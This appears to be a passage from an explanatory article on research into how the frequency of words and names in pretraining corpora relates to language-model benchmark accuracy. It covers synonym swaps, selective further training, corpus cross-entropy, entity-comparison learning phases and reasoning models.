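The two occurrences of "the" are next to each other, at places 4 and 5. The program finds the first and last match by repeatedly halving the part of the list it searches, and their positions give the count. With 1.4 trillion tokens, this takes about forty halvings, and a count takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. An index of that size took two days to build on one large server and fills 10 terabytes of disk. Liu and colleagues indexed 5 trillion tokens from four public corpora, including the Pile, and put a search page online.

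Someone could use such an index to count "23 times" separately from 23 in dates and prices. That would help test whether a number's total count is a proxy for how often it appears in multiplications. The index holds no model scores, so the user still has to run the model.

In *Lexical Popularity*, Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli (2026) combined these counts with model scores. They tested two Pythia models, which EleutherAI trained on the Pile, and two OLMo models, which the Allen Institute for AI trained on the open corpus Dolma. For each test instance, they looked up every seven-token sequence and scored it from 1 to 10 according to which tenth of the counts it fell into. The instance's popularity is the average of these scores. Where a model had to choose between two answers, they measured how much more popular the correct answer was than the wrong one.

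They then split each benchmark at the median. On PIQA, the everyday-physics benchmark also in Snoopy, accuracy differed by up to 20% between the halves. The difference was small on grammar tests from the BLiMP benchmark, and there was no clear difference on WinoGrande, a test of identifying what a pronoun refers to.

Comparing the two options, unlike a Snoopy plot, can show whether the familiarity of the wording might explain a model's accuracy. The model's answer to each question is the option to which it assigns the higher probability, so a model that merely gave familiar phrases higher probability would do well whenever the correct option had the more familiar wording. The PIQA result fits that explanation, but it is a correlation, and questions whose correct answer uses everyday phrases may simply be easier.

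Ruzzetti and colleagues also checked whether the models had memorised the test questions. One measure was how readily a model could complete a question from its first half. These measures predicted the model's correct answers no better than always guessing that it would be right. This agrees with the 2022 arithmetic study, where memorised sums didn't seem to explain the whole effect. However, neither test can detect every kind of memorisation.

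### Swapping words for synonyms

Ruzzetti and colleagues then reworded the questions while trying to keep their meaning. For each noun and verb, a language model chose the sense from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning, and a program picked a random synonym with that sense. The replacements were usually rarer in the training corpus than the originals. Comparing each question with its reworded version avoids the problem that questions with rare words may be about harder topics.

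Across the four models, accuracy fell by between 16.25% and 27.5% of its original value on PIQA, COPA (choosing a cause or effect) and LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage). The table shows the results for Pythia 6.9B. Its last column accounts for guessing, which would get half of the two-option questions right.

| Task | Original accuracy | After swaps | Share of accuracy lost | Share of accuracy above chance lost |
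|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 67.1% | 48.9% | 27% | not applicable |
| PIQA | 75.2% | 62.6% | 17% | 50% |
| COPA | 80.0% | 58.0% | 28% | 73% |
| WinoGrande | 60.7% | 56.4% | 7% | 41% |
| Determiner–noun agreement | 94.5% | 82.2% | 13% | 28% |
| Subject–verb agreement | 87.2% | 74.7% | 14% | 34% |
| Verb argument structure | 81.2% | 70.8% | 13% | 33% |

The researchers conclude that models depend on familiar words mainly in tasks that require knowledge of the world, and less in grammar. WinoGrande fits this pattern once guessing is taken into account, since the model lost a larger share of its accuracy there than on the grammar tasks. Without that adjustment the loss on WinoGrande was only 7%, but the model was not far above chance to begin with.

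The table leaves out a fourth grammar task, anaphor agreement (choosing between words such as "himself" and "herself"), because its published figures conflict. Ruzzetti and colleagues report grammar losses of 6.95% to 15.64%, with the lowest figures coming from this task. The accuracies printed beside those lowest figures imply losses of 11% to 14%, and an appendix gives original scores near 99% instead of 75%.

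Odd wording probably caused part of the drop. One COPA item changed from "The woman was arrested. She committed assault." to "The woman was collared. She perpetrated assault." In a grammar item, "explore that museum" became "search that museum", which means something different. People might also find such sentences harder, but the study has no human scores for comparison.

To check whether the new sentences kept the original meaning, the researchers used Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to compare 50 pairs of sentences from each task. It rated about 95% of the pairs as equivalent. They instructed it not to penalize unusual words, so the check doesn't measure how natural the new sentences were. A version of the same model had also chosen the word senses, which makes shared mistakes more likely.

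In LAMBADA, the swap can also change the word the model has to predict. In the paper's example, it replaces the passage's final word, "registration", with "enrollment". A reader who understood the passage perfectly could still answer "registration" and be marked wrong.

Swapping in a synonym can also make a grammar question invalid, because the two words may not fit the same sentence pattern. *FreqBLiMP* (2026), which tests grammar with words of controlled rarity, gives two reasons why not every drop in accuracy shows a loss of grammatical knowledge: some rare words don't fit the construction, and some make the test sentence ambiguous. In one set of passive sentences, seven models' average accuracy fell from 80.4% with common words to 65.8% with the rarest. In a set of sentences starting with "there", it rose slightly, from 86.0% to 88.6%.

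The opposite experiment makes questions more ordinary. *Adam's Law* (2026) claims that models do better on paraphrases with more frequent wording, including in mathematical reasoning. This supports the link between wording and accuracy, but more frequent wording is usually also more natural. To separate the two, a researcher would need pairs of wordings that differ in frequency but that people find equally natural.

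### Training on chosen text

Training a model on different text tests more directly whether the text causes the difference in accuracy. In *Backtracking Mathematical Reasoning of Language Models to the Pretraining Data*, Razeghi, Ivison and colleagues (2023) trained the finished Pythia 2.8B further on selected parts of the Pile. Pythia had already been trained on the Pile, so this roughly amounted to giving those parts more weight. They compared each resulting model with one trained further on a random sample.

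The table shows accuracy after 2,000 more training steps. The word problems are school-level, and the solved examples in their prompt show the reasoning step by step.

| Further training text | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition | Two-digit multiplication | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 4.0% | 1.0% | 13.9% |
| Random sample | 62.5% | 4.5% | 2.0% | 12.8% |
| Mathematics questions and answers | 89.0% | 44.5% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
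| Text with numerals and words such as "thus" | 54.5% | 3.5% | 1.0% | 13.1% |
| Computer code with comments | 41.5% | 5.0% | 1.5% | 15.8% |

The mathematics questions had a large effect on addition. The researchers had first removed the test questions they found among them. The text with numerals did not improve addition, though it presumably contained many numbers. The researchers selected this text with a regular expression (a search pattern), and it included medical papers and legal proceedings. So the kind of text a number appears in seems to matter more than how often it appears. A Snoopy plot can't show this because it uses one total count per number.

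The multiplication results are too weak to support much of a conclusion. Each arithmetic score comes from 200 questions, so the rise from 2% to 4% is four extra correct answers. The word problem results are also hard to interpret, because a model that has just been trained on millions of bare questions and answers may have become less likely to write out steps. The study also varied whole kinds of text, so the effect of changing only the frequency of particular numbers remains unknown.

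### One set of questions, several corpora

Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, trained models from scratch on four web corpora: C4, DCLM, FineWeb-Edu and OpenWebText. They cite the 2022 arithmetic study as earlier work on already trained models, where it is hard to separate the effect of the corpus from that of the training method. In their study, models of the same size shared a training recipe, and all models answered the same benchmark questions, so differences in question difficulty can't explain why one corpus gave better results than another.

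To measure how well a corpus matches a benchmark, they used unigram cross-entropy:

$$\mathrm{UCE}(Q,P) = -\sum_{w} Q(w)\,\log_2 P(w)$$

Here *Q(w)* is the share of the benchmark's words that are *w*, and *P(w)* is the same share for the corpus. The result is in bits, and a lower value means that the benchmark's words are more common in the corpus. Suppose a benchmark consisted of two words in equal amounts. If each made up one in 1,024 words of the corpus, the cross-entropy would be 10 bits, and it would rise to 11 bits if the second word made up one in 4,096 instead.

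Kim and colleagues trained models with 400 million to 3.36 billion parameters on C4, DCLM or FineWeb-Edu and tested them on ten benchmarks. On every benchmark, a corpus with lower cross-entropy gave higher accuracy. Three corpora can be ranked in only six ways, so the rankings by cross-entropy and accuracy could easily match by luck on one benchmark, but a match on all ten is harder to attribute to luck. C4 is older and generally considered lower in quality than the other two corpora, yet it had the lowest cross-entropy and the highest accuracy on PIQA and HellaSwag.

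The corpora still differ in topic and style, so the researchers ran a second test within single corpora. They pooled the words from seven target benchmarks and calculated how removing each document would change the cross-entropy. Then they kept the best-matching 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of documents and trained a 1.34-billion-parameter model on 70 billion tokens from each selection.

On DCLM, average accuracy on the seven targets rose by about 14 percentage points for each bit that cross-entropy fell, and the five results lay almost on a straight line. On FineWeb-Edu, it rose by about 8 points per bit. The actual gains were smaller because the filter changed cross-entropy by only a fraction of a bit. On FineWeb-Edu, the strictest filter lowered cross-entropy from 11.32 to 10.93 bits and raised accuracy from 59.1% to 61.9%.

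Average accuracy on four other benchmarks showed no consistent trend. If the filter had merely picked better-written documents, those scores should probably have risen too. Leaked questions don't explain much of the gain either. In one DCLM comparison, the filter's gain fell only from 4.13 points to 3.40 after the researchers removed documents that overlapped with the benchmarks and retrained.

But documents that share a benchmark's vocabulary also tend to cover the same topics. A model trained on more text about kitchens and tools may do better on PIQA because it has read more relevant facts, in which case word frequency would correlate with accuracy without causing it. Kim and colleagues also found that cross-entropy failed to rank the corpora correctly for grammar or for MathQA, an arithmetic benchmark. Their method therefore works best on the language benchmarks in Snoopy and is little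 help with the multiplication result that prompted the tool.

### Changing how often names appear

Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, changed word frequency itself. They used questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. A model can compare the two areas, or it can name the country that appears more often in its training data. France has about 211.5 million mentions in the training corpus of OLMo-2, a later family of OLMo models, while Brazil has 67.3 million, so the shortcut wrongly picks France. It often works, however, because larger countries tend to get more mentions.

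The researchers trained small models, with 163 million parameters, on ordinary text plus a small proportion of sentences stating correct comparisons. At intervals during training, they fitted a formula that predicted the models' choices from which name had appeared more often so far, which came first in the question, and which country was larger. They judged how much each factor mattered by leaving it out and checking how much worse the predictions became.

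When comparison sentences made up 0.1% of the text, the models went through three phases. At first they tended to choose the more frequent name, most strongly around step 200. Next they favoured whichever country was in a particular position in the question. From about step 2,500 they increasingly chose the larger country. When comparison sentences made up 0.01% of the text or none of it, the models never got past the position phase, and at 1% they skipped that phase.

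Chan and colleagues then selected the ordinary text so that all countries appeared about equally often. The frequency phase became much weaker, and it nearly disappeared when they balanced the comparison sentences too. Models trained on fully balanced text also learned the correct comparison soonest. This is stronger evidence of a causal effect than a Snoopy plot can give, though the selection changed more than the counts. Balancing the names meant dropping articles about United States politics, for example, and adding ones about less-mentioned places.

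The researchers looked for the same phases in copies of OLMo-2 models saved during training, with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. For country area, all four models' answers first followed frequency and then position, but only the two largest models learned to compare the areas. In the first saved copy of the 32-billion-parameter model, frequency was the best predictor for 15 of 18 variants of the task. Eight of those variants asked for the smaller item, where choosing the more frequent name is usually wrong. The researchers didn't change the OLMo-2 models' training text, so the causal evidence comes only from the smaller models.

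In the small models trained on naturally skewed text, the frequency bias shrank during training, but even late in training the models were more accurate when the correct answer was the more common name. A model that does better on common terms than on rare ones may therefore have learned the right method and still favour the terms it has seen most. This could also be true of GPT-J-6B's multiplication, although comparing countries is a very different task.

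### Reasoning models and undisclosed corpora

Reasoning models have extra training to work through a problem in writing before they answer. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, on simple ciphers. It decoded 92% of messages correctly when the answer was very probable text, but only 47% when the answer was very improbable. Its accuracy depended less on how common the cipher was than earlier models' accuracy did.

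The clearest evidence from more recent models comes from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), which compared facts from Wikipedia's most and least visited pages. Google's Gemini-3-Pro could complete 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones when given the text leading up to them. When asked about the same facts in ordinary questions, without reasoning first, it answered correctly for 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones. Reasoning narrowed that gap from about 21 points to 12.5. For this model, then, rarity mostly affected whether it could retrieve a fact.

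An open reasoning model gave a different result on questions about supplied documents. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced the real names in 100 documents with invented ones and tested OLMo-3-7B-Think on both versions. If familiarity with the names helped, accuracy should have dropped more for documents with more common names. The correlation was −0.10 (95% confidence interval −0.25 to 0.03), so there was no clear relationship. However, the answers were in the documents, so the model had less need to remember anything about the names.

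In *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) prompted OLMo 2 13B Instruct, a chat model, to solve school word problems step by step. Its accuracy fell from 82.0% to 25.6% when they changed the numbers to rarer forms or rewrote the problems in unusual formats. But the changes included longer numbers, decimals and base 2, which make the calculation harder as well as less familiar, so the result can't show how much of the fall was due to frequency.

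Li and colleagues chose this model partly because they knew of only two families, OLMo and Pythia, with fully open and indexed training data. Pythia scored below 5% on the original word problems, too low for their purpose. Calderon and colleagues had no access to the training data of Gemini-3-Pro, so they used page views as a stand-in for frequency. Page views measure what people look up, which may differ a good deal from what a model was trained on. Without the corpus, an outside researcher can still reword questions or compare popular facts with obscure ones, but can't count the word frequencies that Snoopy plots on its horizontal axis.
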